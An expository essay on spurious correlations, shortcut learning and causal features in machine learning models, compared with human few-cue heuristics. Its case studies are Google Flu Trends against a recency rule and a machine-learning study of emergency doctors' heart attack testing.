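# Causal structure and spurious correlation in models that use many features, compared with human reasoning from few cues

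## Features, causes and spurious correlations

In machine learning, a program works out a rule for prediction from examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Each example pairs measurements with an outcome, such as a patient's test results with a diagnosis, or the pixels of a photograph with the name of the animal in it. The resulting rule is called a model, and it can use thousands of measurements at once, which people can seldom do. Because models use more of the evidence, they might come closer than people do to the causes of what they predict. But the extra variables might only bring more coincidental patterns, which fail as soon as conditions change.

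Fairly solid evidence shows that people judge from only a few cues. *The Flatland Fallacy* (Jolly and Chang, 2018) reviews work on school admissions, personality ratings and criminal evaluations, where many factors could matter but people use "just a handful of dimensions". People give some factors too much weight and ignore others entirely. Psychologists have long responded by calling for statistical models that combine more dimensions than a clinician can.

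People can still judge well using little information. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as mental processes that ignore part of the information. On the classical view, saving effort this way reduces accuracy, but they treat that as something to test case by case, since many real decisions violate the assumptions behind the supposedly rational models.

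### Causes, effects and common causes

A feature is a measured property of an input that a model can use, such as a blood pressure reading or the colour of a patch in a photograph. A cue is a feature that a person uses to make a judgement. Someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it rained has used one cue.

Rain and wet streets, the example in *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016), illustrate two directions of prediction. Someone who hears rain and predicts a wet street is using a causal feature, one that influences the outcome, so changing it would change the outcome. Someone who sees a wet street and infers rain is using an anti-causal feature, one that the outcome, in this case rain, influences. Anti-causal prediction is common in machine learning. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of programs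 that read handwriting. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7, and the program infers the intention from the image.

Whether a model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects matters once conditions change. Suppose that rain always wets the street, and that sprinklers wet it on one dry day in ten. In a month when it rains on half the days, a wet street indicates rain with a probability of about 91%. In a month when it rains on one day in twenty, that falls to about 34%, although rain wets the street exactly as before. Schölkopf and colleagues base their analysis on the assumption that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect does not depend on how often the cause occurs. Where this holds, predictions from causes remain reliable when the causes become more or less common, but predictions from effects may not. A causal feature is not automatically stable,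 however, because the mechanism can change. If a city lays porous asphalt, for example, rain stops being a good predictor of wet streets.

Two variables can also move together because something else drives both. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn, so ice cream sales predict sunburn. The weather is a confounder, a variable that influences both a feature and the outcome. Ice cream sales are a confounded feature. If nobody recorded the temperature, it is a hidden confounder.

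Some non-causal correlations are very dependable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not brighten the night, yet a model that predicted tides from night-time light might do reasonably well. Night-time light is a stable non-causal feature, meaning that it does not cause the outcome but keeps the same relation to it across the conditions considered. Such a feature cannot support an intervention, which is a change made to a variable from outside. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the number of storks helps to predict the human birth rate, but this is no reason to expect that adding storks would raise the birth rate.

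### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, whether it comes from chance or from a common cause. Some work on AI uses the same definition. For example, *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, calls an association spurious whenever there is no true causal link behind it. By that definition, the link between tides and night-time light is spurious, even if it is useful.

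Most machine learning researchers use "spurious" differently, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 works and found at least four reasons for calling a correlation spurious. They took a random sample of 200 papers from the 713 found in a literature search, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 heavily cited ones.

A correlation may be called spurious because the feature is irrelevant to the task. Bell and Wang show how much relevance depends on the way someone has set up the task. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes a picture of an angler holding up a tench. Because the label is "tench", only the fish counts as relevant, even though the picture is plainly of the angler too.

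Other researchers call a correlation spurious when it fails to generalise to new data. The standard example is a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the green or sandy background and then misclassifies a cow on a beach. Bell and Wang complain, fairly, that researchers rarely say which new data they mean. No correlation holds under every conceivable change, so requiring unlimited generalisation would make every correlation spurious.

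A correlation may also be called spurious because a human would not use it, as when a model recognises animals by the texture of their skin and neglects their shape. This standard is awkward where the aim is to do better than humans. Sometimes the objection is that using the correlation is harmful. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, 95% of the images of people with blond hair show women, and models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well.

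From here on, "spurious correlation" means a non-causal association with the outcome that can weaken, vanish or reverse when conditions change. This definition combines the statistical meaning with the concern about generalisation. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use the term similarly in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, for a correlation that one does not expect to hold in future as it held in the past. Whether a correlation is relevant, resembles what humans use or causes harm is a separate question. The definition is precise only once the changes in conditions are specified, and two more terms help to specify them. A domain is a setting from which data come, such as one hospital, state or year. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on, as when a classifier trained on farm photographs is given holiday photographs.

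Spurious correlations can come from the world or from the way people collect data. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates both with the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear over water more often, so even a perfect sample of nature would contain that correlation. If one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures and none of the others, the signature would also predict the label, but only because of who took the pictures.

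### How models come to use them

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to make its average error on the pooled training data as small as possible. For example, a spam filter might be tuned to make the fewest mistakes on last year's mail. This objective does not distinguish causes from correlates, as *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) points out for models that estimate age. Training therefore uses non-causal features when they lower the average error.

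Pooling data from different sources makes spurious correlations harder to detect, because it hides how the correlations vary between sources. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow photographs from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is not fixed, but shuffling the two sets together leaves only an average.

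A shortcut is a rule, such as "green means cow", that works on data like the training data but fails on other data where the intended rule would still work. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple neural network, a model made of layers of adjustable connections, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location rather than shape.

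At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Researchers can distinguish these rules by measuring out-of-domain accuracy, meaning accuracy on data from domains not seen in training, but not by measuring in-domain accuracy, meaning accuracy on new data from the training domains. It seems a little unfair to call the network's answer a mistake, since Geirhos and colleagues concede that nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule. Animals can also learn unintended rules. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, but could no longer do so once experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

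Researchers still have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, identify three in use. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure under distribution shift, others by its lack of a causal link, and others by its sensitivity to tiny adversarial changes in the input. A feature can meet one of these definitions but not another.

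### Inputs, reliance and causes

Comparisons between people and models often conflate three questions: how many inputs a model has, how many it relies on, and whether the inputs it relies on cause the outcome it predicts.

The star-and-moon network received every pixel and relied on position. We can therefore learn very little about what a model uses by counting its inputs, and networks may rely on one feature even where several would do. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, would change its prediction. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, first looks for attributes that correlate with the labels in the training data and then tests which of them the trained model relies on, which may be a much smaller set.

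Experimenting on a model alone cannot show whether a feature causes the outcome, because that depends on how the world works. People and models may each rely on causes or on features that are not causes, however many they use. A person's single cue may cause the outcome even when none of a model's thousand features do.

### A worked example

A case with two features is small enough to work out completely. It is a version of an example that Arjovsky and colleagues devised and that *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turned into a standard test for learning methods. Let X be a causal feature, Y the outcome and S an anti-causal feature:

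X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1

Y = X + e, where the noise e has mean 0 and variance 1

S = s·Y + u, where the noise u also has mean 0 and variance 1

All three sources of randomness are independent. The number s measures how strongly the outcome influences its effect, and in training s = 1. For example, Y could be the severity of an illness, X exposure to its cause, and S a symptom.

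A model that uses X alone does best by predicting Y = X. It misses by e, so its mean squared error is 1.

Now let the model use both features, with the rule aX + bS. With s = 1, S equals X + e + u, so the prediction misses by

Y − aX − bS = (1 − a − b)X + (1 − b)e − bu.

The three terms are independent and each source has variance 1, so the mean squared error is (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b². Choosing a = 1 − b removes the first term and leaves (1 − b)² + b², which is smallest at b = 1/2, where it equals 0.5. Ordinary training with plenty of data therefore produces the rule (X + S)/2. Its error is half that of the best rule using X alone, so the model with the non-causal feature predicts better on new data from the same domain.

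Then s changes and the rule stays as it was. Since S is now s(X + e) + u, the rule misses by

Y − (X + S)/2 = [(1 − s)X + (2 − s)e − u]/2,

and its mean squared error is ((1 − s)² + (2 − s)² + 1)/4. To find where the extra feature stops paying, set this equal to 1, the error from X alone. That gives s² − 3s + 1 = 0, whose smaller solution is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38.

| s after training | Error using X alone | Error of the trained rule (X + S)/2 | Error if the model is refitted to the new s |
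|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

A non-causal feature, then, helps until its link to the outcome has weakened enough. The link can lose half its strength and the model is still better off with S than without it. Below 0.38 the feature does harm, and by s = −1 the rule is worse than always guessing zero, which would give an error of 2. (The equation has a second solution, near 2.62. A link that grows far too strong also ruins the rule.)

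The last column shows that the harm comes from the old weight on S. A model refitted to the new conditions would use the rule (X + sS)/(1 + s²), with an error of 1/(1 + s²), which is never above 1. At s = −1 the symptom carries as much information as it did in training, but with the opposite sign. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the outcome in training and none in use. That definition is a little too narrow here because it covers only s = 0. At s = 0.3 the feature still adds information, but the trained rule has an error of about 1.1.

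A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same pattern with categories in place of numbers. Shape determined the label, and colour matched the label with probability p in the training data and 1 − p in the test data. As p rose to 0.98, the accuracy of a model trained in the ordinary way rose towards 99% on the training data and fell to 14% on the test data, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A rule that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

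How much weight training puts on the non-causal feature depends on how noisy the causal one is. In the original version of the two-feature example, Arjovsky and colleagues give X and the noise in Y a variance of 10 each in one training domain and 20 each in the other. The best weight on S is then 10/11 in the first domain and 20/21 in the second, which leaves very little weight for X, the cause. They propose looking for a single rule that is optimal in every domain, which in this example uses X alone. They judge rules by the worst case and allow changes that set S to a million, so any weight on S can produce a very large error.

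That is a demanding standard, and someone who expects milder changes can reasonably reject it. If s is equally likely to stay at 1 or drop to 0, the trained rule has an average error of 1, the same as using X alone. If s is more likely to stay at 1, keeping S lowers the average error. Researchers also dispute how often causal features give better predictions on real tabular data.

Some shifts make the non-causal feature more valuable. Suppose s stays at 1 and the variance of e, the noise in the outcome, rises from 1 to 4. The error from X alone rises to 4, while the rule with both features has an error of only 1.25. If instead the variance of the noise in S rises from 1 to 4, the rule with both features again has an error of 1.25, but the error from X alone stays at 1. S is therefore worth keeping only in the first case, but the two cases cannot be told apart from X and S alone, because the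 features have the same joint distribution in both. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) reports simulations of such pairs of shifts, using a method that decides from the new inputs which features to keep. The method chose each set of features as often under one shift as under the other, and its error fell between those of always keeping the doubtful feature and always dropping it.

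## Forecasting flu: many search terms against one recent figure

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated how much flu there was in the United States from Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes the official figures, which give the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness. Those figures arrive one to two weeks late, while Google's estimates took about a day. Google began with millions of candidate features, but a rule with a single cue was later found to be more accurate.

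### How Google chose the search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started from 50 million common search queries and used no prior knowledge about flu. They calculated each query's share of all searches in each week, then tested how well that share alone matched the CDC's figure in each of nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. They ranked the queries by their average correlation with the CDC's figures in weeks left out of the fitting. Then they tried adding together different numbers of top-ranked queries and kept the top 45, which gave the best match.

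The final model was a single equation:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + e

Here P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the 45 queries' combined share of searches, e is the error, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The model used 45 of the 50 million candidate queries, combined into one number. Ginsberg and colleagues trained it on data from 128 weeks between 2003 and 2007. Its estimates for 42 later weeks had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

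Ginsberg and colleagues classed all 45 queries as related to flu, but 19 of the next 55 in the ranking were unrelated. Those 19, which included searches about high school basketball, made up more than half of the search volume for the 55. Accuracy fell steeply when the researchers added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". Americans search for both topics in winter, when flu is also common.

Among 50 million candidate queries, some unrelated ones will match the flu figures by luck. If only one in a million did, there would be 50. Requiring a match in nine regions makes chance matches much less likely, but it does less to exclude seasonal queries, because winter comes to all nine regions. The training data covered only four winters, so there were few chances to see a query that rose every winter diverge from flu.

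Searches for basketball are a confounded feature because the time of year affects both the searches and flu. Searches for flu symptoms are largely anti-causal because people make them as a result of being ill. As long as flu keeps to its usual season, we cannot distinguish the two kinds of query by their correlation with flu.

### The missed wave and the overestimates

Swine flu, a new strain, broke out in the spring of 2009. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, report that Google's model failed to predict the outbreak and that Google then raised the number of search queries in the model to about 160. The updated model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found that the mean squared error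 of Google's regional estimates was more than ten times as high in the 2012–13 season as in any other season from 2009 to 2015.

Even the anti-causal queries were unreliable, because people search for flu when they are worried as well as when they are ill. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates. Google was also changing its search page in those years, for example by suggesting further searches, which affects how often people enter a given phrase.

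Adding the queries together made the estimates worse, because a model that uses only the total cannot give a misleading query less weight. Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, recomputed the original type of model from Google's own data. Over 21 weeks of overestimates in 2011–12, the query "rsv", the abbreviation for a different respiratory virus, accounted for 24.5% of the model's signal, while "flu symptoms" accounted for 17.5%.

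### One recent figure

Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested Google Flu Trends against a rule they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that the share of doctor visits that are flu-related will be the same this week as last week. The rule has no parameters to fit. The test covered every week for which Google's estimates exist, from March 2007 to August 2015. On average, the rule missed the CDC's figure by 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google. The rule was also closer in most weeks in each of the ten regions the CDC then used.

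That comparison makes the rule look somewhat better than it was. The CDC revises its figures for weeks after their first release, and Kandula and Shaman object that earlier studies used the final versions, which nobody had at the time. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with first-release figures, for the weeks where those exist, the average errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. A regression with two fitted parameters, using the same recent figure, did slightly better than the rule, with an average error of 0.24.

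The rule works because flu usually changes little from one week to the next, but its predictions always lag by a week. If the true shares in four successive weeks are 2%, 3%, 4% and 3%, its predictions for the last three are 2%, 3% and 4%, each wrong by one percentage point. The choice of cue also matters. A version that used the figure from the previous season missed by 0.73 percentage points.

The recency rule was more accurate largely because it used a better cue, the CDC's latest figure, which Google's equation left out. The result doesn't simply show that fewer features work better, because Google's equation also had only one explanatory variable.

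That cue is not a cause of flu in the ordinary sense. People who were infected last week infect others this week, and the figure only counts the doctor visits that some of them made. If a clerk had entered the wrong number, the error would not have given anyone flu. The recency rule is frugal, but someone deciding whether to close schools could not use it to predict what closing them would do.

### The argument for few cues

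Psychologists use the term less-is-more effect for cases, such as this flu example, where a model that ignores information predicts better than one that uses it. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe another rule of this kind, which managers use to predict whether customers will buy again. It predicts that customers will do so if they have bought something in the last nine months, and otherwise that they won't. At an airline, the rule was wrong for 23% of customers and a standard statistical model was wrong for 27%. At a clothing firm, the figures were 17% and 25%. At an online CD retailer, the two did equally well.

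Take-the-best, the best-known rule of this kind that uses several cues, chooses between two options. Doctors use similarly short decision trees in emergency medicine. The following example adapts one from *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018). The task is to predict which of two football teams will win, and the table shows which team each cue favoured in five past matches.

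| Match | Won the last meeting | Higher in the league | More recent goals | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | equal | B |
| 2 | B | A | A | B |
| 3 | B | equal | equal | A |
| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |

The first step is to calculate each cue's validity, which is the share of its predictions that were correct, leaving out ties. The last meeting was right in 4 matches out of 5, league position in 3 out of 4, and recent goals in 2 out of 3. The second step is to rank the cues by validity, which here is the order of the columns. For a new match, take-the-best goes down this ranking until it reaches a cue that favours one team. It then predicts that team and stops.

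Suppose A won the last meeting, but B is higher in the league and has scored more goals. Take-the-best predicts A and ignores the other two cues. Tallying, a rule that counts the cues on each side, predicts B by two to one. If the last meeting had been a draw, take-the-best would have used league position next and predicted B.

Neither rule accounts for overlap between cues. League position and recent goals never favor different teams in the table, so recent goals may add very little, yet tallying gives them the same weight as the other cues. A regression on all three cues would estimate the overlap, which is an advantage if there are enough matches to estimate it from.

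The usual explanation for less-is-more effects starts by imagining the same model trained many times, on different samples of the same size. Bias is the difference between the average of its predictions and the truth. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. Then

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise,

where no model can remove the noise. Adding parameters tends to lower the bias and raise the variance, while a rule with nothing to fit has no variance at all.

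For example, let Y = bX + e, where X and e are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true value of b is 0.9. A forecaster who assumes that b = 1 adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the squared error, however much data there is. An estimate of b from n past cases is right on average, but its variance adds about 1/n. With 20 cases that is 0.05, so assuming b = 1 is better. With 100 cases the two approaches are equal, and with 400 the estimate adds only 0.0025. Ignoring the data therefore gives a smaller error when the sample is small and the assumption is close to the truth.

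Parpart and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. They used ten cues, such as the number of bedrooms, to predict which of two houses had sold for more. On new pairs of houses, take-the-best was more accurate than ordinary regression after training on 20 pairs, but less accurate after training on 100.

### When conditions change

If b itself changes, more data from before the change cannot help, and either assuming b = 1 or estimating b from the old data may give the smaller error. Suppose b rises from 0.9 to 1.1. Assuming b = 1 still adds 0.01 to the error, while a perfect estimate of the old value adds 0.04. If b instead falls to 0.7, the assumption adds 0.09 and the old estimate again adds 0.04.

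Katsikopoulos and colleagues defend what they call the unstable-world principle, which holds that simple rules tend to do well where the future may differ unpredictably from the past, and complex algorithms tend to do well where conditions are stable. The economist Jennifer Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules. But she doubts that the accuracy of the forecasts comes from simplicity, and argues that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability.

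*Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (Katsikopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes Castle's own analysis of a series whose average level shifts without the forecaster noticing. Just after the shift, the recency rule has no expected bias, but the model that was optimal before the shift is biased. Suppose the flu figure usually hovers around 2%, and a fitted model predicts each week's value as halfway between last week's value and 2%. If the usual level rises to 4%, the model will keep predicting about 3%, while the recency rule will predict about 4%.

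Castle seems to have the stronger argument. The recency rule adapts to the shift because it resets to the newest figure each week. A rule that always predicted 2% would be even simpler but do worse than either the recency rule or the search-term model.

### Using more information well

Parpart and colleagues challenge the idea that ignoring information is ever the best policy. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights on the cues to minimise

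(sum of squared errors) + θ · (sum of squared weights).

With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero and is equivalent to a stronger prior, which is an assumption the forecaster makes about the weights before looking at the data. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the forecaster knows in advance which way each cue points. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights all shrink towards zero but become equal relative to one another. Choosing between two options depends only on the weights' relative sizes, so the result is tallying. A different prior, which suppresses only what the data show about overlap between cues, gives take-the-best as it becomes infinitely strong.

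These heuristics are therefore extreme settings of models that can also use all the data. On 20 datasets that psychologists had used to compare heuristics with regression, Parpart and colleagues found that a prior of intermediate strength always did best. The example with b shows why. With 100 cases, assuming b = 1 adds 0.01 to the error, and so does estimating b. Averaging 1 and the estimate halves both the bias and the scatter, so the added error is only 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005.

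This reply is strong when the problem is a small sample. It is weaker when conditions change, because Parpart and colleagues drew their training and test pairs at random from the same datasets. They also found the best strength by comparing accuracy on the test pairs, but a forecaster has to choose it beforehand.

Penalising the weights did help with flu. Lampos and colleagues fitted a penalised regression that gave each query its own weight. Over five seasons, its average percentage error was about 42% lower than that of Google's original type of model. For the weeks of overestimates in 2011–12, the penalised model used 316 queries and the original used 66. The larger model was more accurate because it depended less on any single query.

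A more flexible model did better still, without finding causes. In 2012–13, its most influential group of queries centred on "nba injury report" and had 62% of the influence, while a group about flu came second with 31.5%. Professional basketball is a good indicator of winter, so these queries were a useful non-causal feature in an ordinary season, but they would not have helped detect a new virus in spring.

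The fairest way to test whether search data are useful is to add them to recent official figures. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) did this with Google's estimates and reduced the error on new weeks by 16.0% to 52.7%, compared with a model that used only past flu levels. Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's estimates using the official rates and Google's estimates from the preceding weeks. The correction cut the mean squared error by 44% in ordinary seasons, and from 5.75 to 0.62 in the disastrous 2012–13 season. Adding the corrected estimates to forecasts based on official figures lowered the error by about 10% one week ahead and 19% four weeks ahead. Search data improved the forecasts, but the recent official figures contributed most of the accuracy.

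Later models combine these remedies. ARGO is a penalised regression on search data and past flu levels that researchers refit every week to the latest two years of data. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* adapts it to eight Latin American countries. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* reports that, in American states, a version that also used electronic health records outperformed both Google Flu Trends and a model based only on the previous 52 weeks of flu figures.

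Using fewer search terms can still help if they are chosen well. In *Learning from pandemics*, Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) grouped 42 flu-related search terms by how their popularity rose and fell during the 2009 pandemic, when both illness and worry were at their height. One group of nine terms followed case numbers most closely, and another group followed media coverage. They then trained models on flu seasons after the pandemic and tested them on later ones. The nine terms predicted better than all 42 in four of six tests, equally well in one, and worse in the other. They also beat more than 90% of randomly chosen sets of nine in five of the six tests, so the advantage did not come only from using fewer terms.

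An automatic method that drops uninformative terms was about as accurate as the group of nine, but it selected different terms in different seasons. Simple linear regression also beat random forests, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees, in five of the six tests. A random forest cannot predict a value higher than any in its training data, and the 2018 flu season was unusually severe. Choosing terms helped less for COVID-19, where testing and public behaviour kept changing. For example, "loss of smell" became much less predictive after early 2022.

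## Testing for heart attack: doctors' few cues against thousands of variables

Emergency doctors have to decide which patients to test for a heart attack, which happens when a blockage in a coronary artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. A stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise, costs about $4,000. Catheterisation, which passes a thin tube into the arteries, costs nearly $30,000 and carries a small risk of stroke, but the cardiologist can open a blockage with a stent during the same procedure. Some researchers think doctors use too few cues to make this decision, while others think they would do well with three.

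When a doctor decides not to test a patient for a heart attack, nobody learns what the test would have found, whereas the official flu figure eventually arrived for every week.

### Tests that found nothing

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large urban teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. It left out patients unlikely to benefit from treatment, such as those aged 80 or over. Doctors tested for a blockage in 2.9% of the visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then received a stent or heart surgery, which the paper counts as a sign that the test found a blockage.

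Their model used 16,405 features, all known when the patient arrived. These were demographic details, the main symptom noted at the front desk, and two years of diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs such as blood pressure. The model combined decision trees with a penalised regression. They trained it on a random three quarters of the patients and tested it on the rest.

Tests found a blockage in 1% of tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk and 55% of those in the highest tenth. On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life gained, well under the $150,000 that health economists commonly accept. In the lowest-risk fifth, it cost $1,352,466 per year of life gained. By the $150,000 standard, doctors could have skipped 62% of their tests.

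This is strong evidence of over-testing because it depends only on tests that doctors actually did. The model may be wrong about why these patients were at low risk, but the tests still found almost nothing.

### Patients without a test result

Under-testing is much harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the group with the highest predicted risk, but they may have had good reasons for not testing the others. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks and can read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the model had access to neither.

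Suppose 100 patients have identical records, which don't include their ECGs. Twenty have an abnormal ECG, and ten of those have a blockage. Of the 80 with a normal ECG, two have a blockage. If doctors test only the 20 with an abnormal ECG, a model trained on the results will predict a 50% risk for the other 80, whose true risk is 2.5%.

Doctors had found 266 blockages among the hospital patients held out to test the model. Taken at face value, the model implied another 2,738 among untested high-risk patients, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer call implausible. When they added ECG recordings, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had them.

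They therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days, counting heart attacks confirmed by a blood test, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths. Clinical decision rules recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, 6.8% in the second-highest-risk group and 15.6% in the highest-risk group, which made up only 0.15% of the untested.

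Doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in many of these patients, rather than recognising the danger and judging them too frail for treatment. A doctor who suspects a blockage will normally at least order an ECG and a troponin test, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. Among high-risk untested patients, 4.3% of those with no ECG had an adverse event, as did 6.6% of those with no troponin test. These figures cannot show that testing would have helped, because people can die within a month for other reasons.

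### Differences between shifts

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a natural experiment, in which circumstances assign people to different treatments almost at random. The nurses who first assess patients influence what doctors do later, for example by mentioning that someone with chest pain is sweating. Doctors therefore test more often on some shifts than on others, and patients do not choose their shift by its testing rate. For each patient, Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculated how often the other patients on the same shift were tested. This analysis used a slightly different sample that included only each patient's first visit.

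On average, patients on high-testing shifts were no healthier a year later. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, mortality over the year was 2.6 percentage points (34%) lower for those on the highest-testing shifts than for those on the lowest-testing ones.

This is the best evidence in the study that doctors miss patients who need a test, but it depends on the shift affecting long-term health only through testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that a generally better team would also have helped low-risk patients, and they found no sign of that. But a team that is quick to notice heart trouble might also get high-risk patients drugs or closer monitoring sooner. The effect is also surprisingly large, which makes its exact size less credible than its direction. On the quarter of shifts where doctors tested least, 5.8% of the highest-risk patients had a test, compared with 32.3%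 on the quarter where they tested most. Even if that whole gap produced the fall in mortality, there would be one fewer death for about every ten extra tests.

The low-testing shifts tested the lowest-risk patients 87% less often than the high-testing shifts did, and the highest-risk patients 82% less often, so they did not save tests by choosing patients better. A hospital that simply pushed its doctors to test less would lose useful tests along with wasteful ones. In a cautious simulation, Mullainathan and Obermeyer dropped the low-value tests and added new ones equal to 15.6% of the current number. Total testing fell by 47%, and 29% of the resulting tests went to patients whom doctors do not test now.

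They repeated the main analysis on 4.4 million visits by patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. They estimated that 52.6% of these patients' tests were wasteful and that doctors should have added at least 17.9% more tests. Insurance claims contain no ECGs, laboratory values or shift times, so the evidence of under-testing is weaker in the national data than in the hospital data.

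A randomised trial could show directly whether doctors make better decisions when they see a model's predictions. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a pilot trial of this kind. The model in the trial predicts death from any cause within 31 days, a broader target than a coronary blockage.

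### Working out which variables doctors use

Obermeyer's 2023 slides, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, described the next step as comparing "16,381 vs. 50 variables" to see which looks more like the physician. The contrast is misleading because 16,381 is the number of features available to the model, while 50 is the number that a model used. The study itself compares 224 variables with 49.

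Those numbers come from the lasso, which works like ridge regression but penalises the weights' absolute values instead of their squares. This sets many weights to exactly zero, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer variables in use. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained lasso models to predict blockages, using anything from no variables to 1,500. They could not have used close to 16,405 variables, because they had only 5,188 tested visits to train on. They then compared each model's predictions for new patients with the test results and with the doctors' decisions about whom to test. The 224-variable model fitted the test results best, and the 49-variable model fitted the doctors' decisions best.

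To check that the difference matters, they fitted two regressions:

T = β₀ + β₁ · R₄₉ + β₂ · (R₂₂₄ − R₄₉) + e

Y = γ₀ + γ₁ · R₄₉ + γ₂ · (R₂₂₄ − R₄₉) + e

T records whether the doctor tested the patient, and Y whether the test found a blockage. R₄₉ and R₂₂₄ are the risks that the two models predict, so the term in brackets is the information that the larger model adds. β₂ should be zero if doctors ignore that information, and γ₂ should be positive if it is useful. The results matched both expectations. Of the high-risk patients doctors did not test, 74% were in the fifth of patients whose risk the 49-variable model understates most.

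A doctor may weigh more or fewer than 49 cues. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained all these models to predict blockages, so a doctor who used hundreds of variables that have little to do with blockages would still look simple by this method. The decisions also come from many doctors, each of whom may use far fewer cues than the group does. The method cannot detect cues that are missing from the records, such as a patient's pallor. There is firmer evidence that the records held useful information that made no visible difference to whom the doctors tested.

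### Chest pain and blood tests

Doctors gave most of the 49 variables roughly sensible weights, since the variables that best predicted a blockage also tended to predict testing. Chest pain was an exception. At the same predicted risk, patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer then looked at whole categories of variables and found that doctors gave too much weight to symptoms. They trained a model on symptoms alone. If doctors weighed symptoms correctly, this model would not help predict whom they test after accounting for the full model's prediction. Patients in the top quarter of symptom risk were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be tested than their predicted risk from the full model justified, the same increase as if their true risk had risen from the middle of the range to the 89th percentile. Doctors also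 gave slightly too much weight to demographic details such as age and sex, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs.

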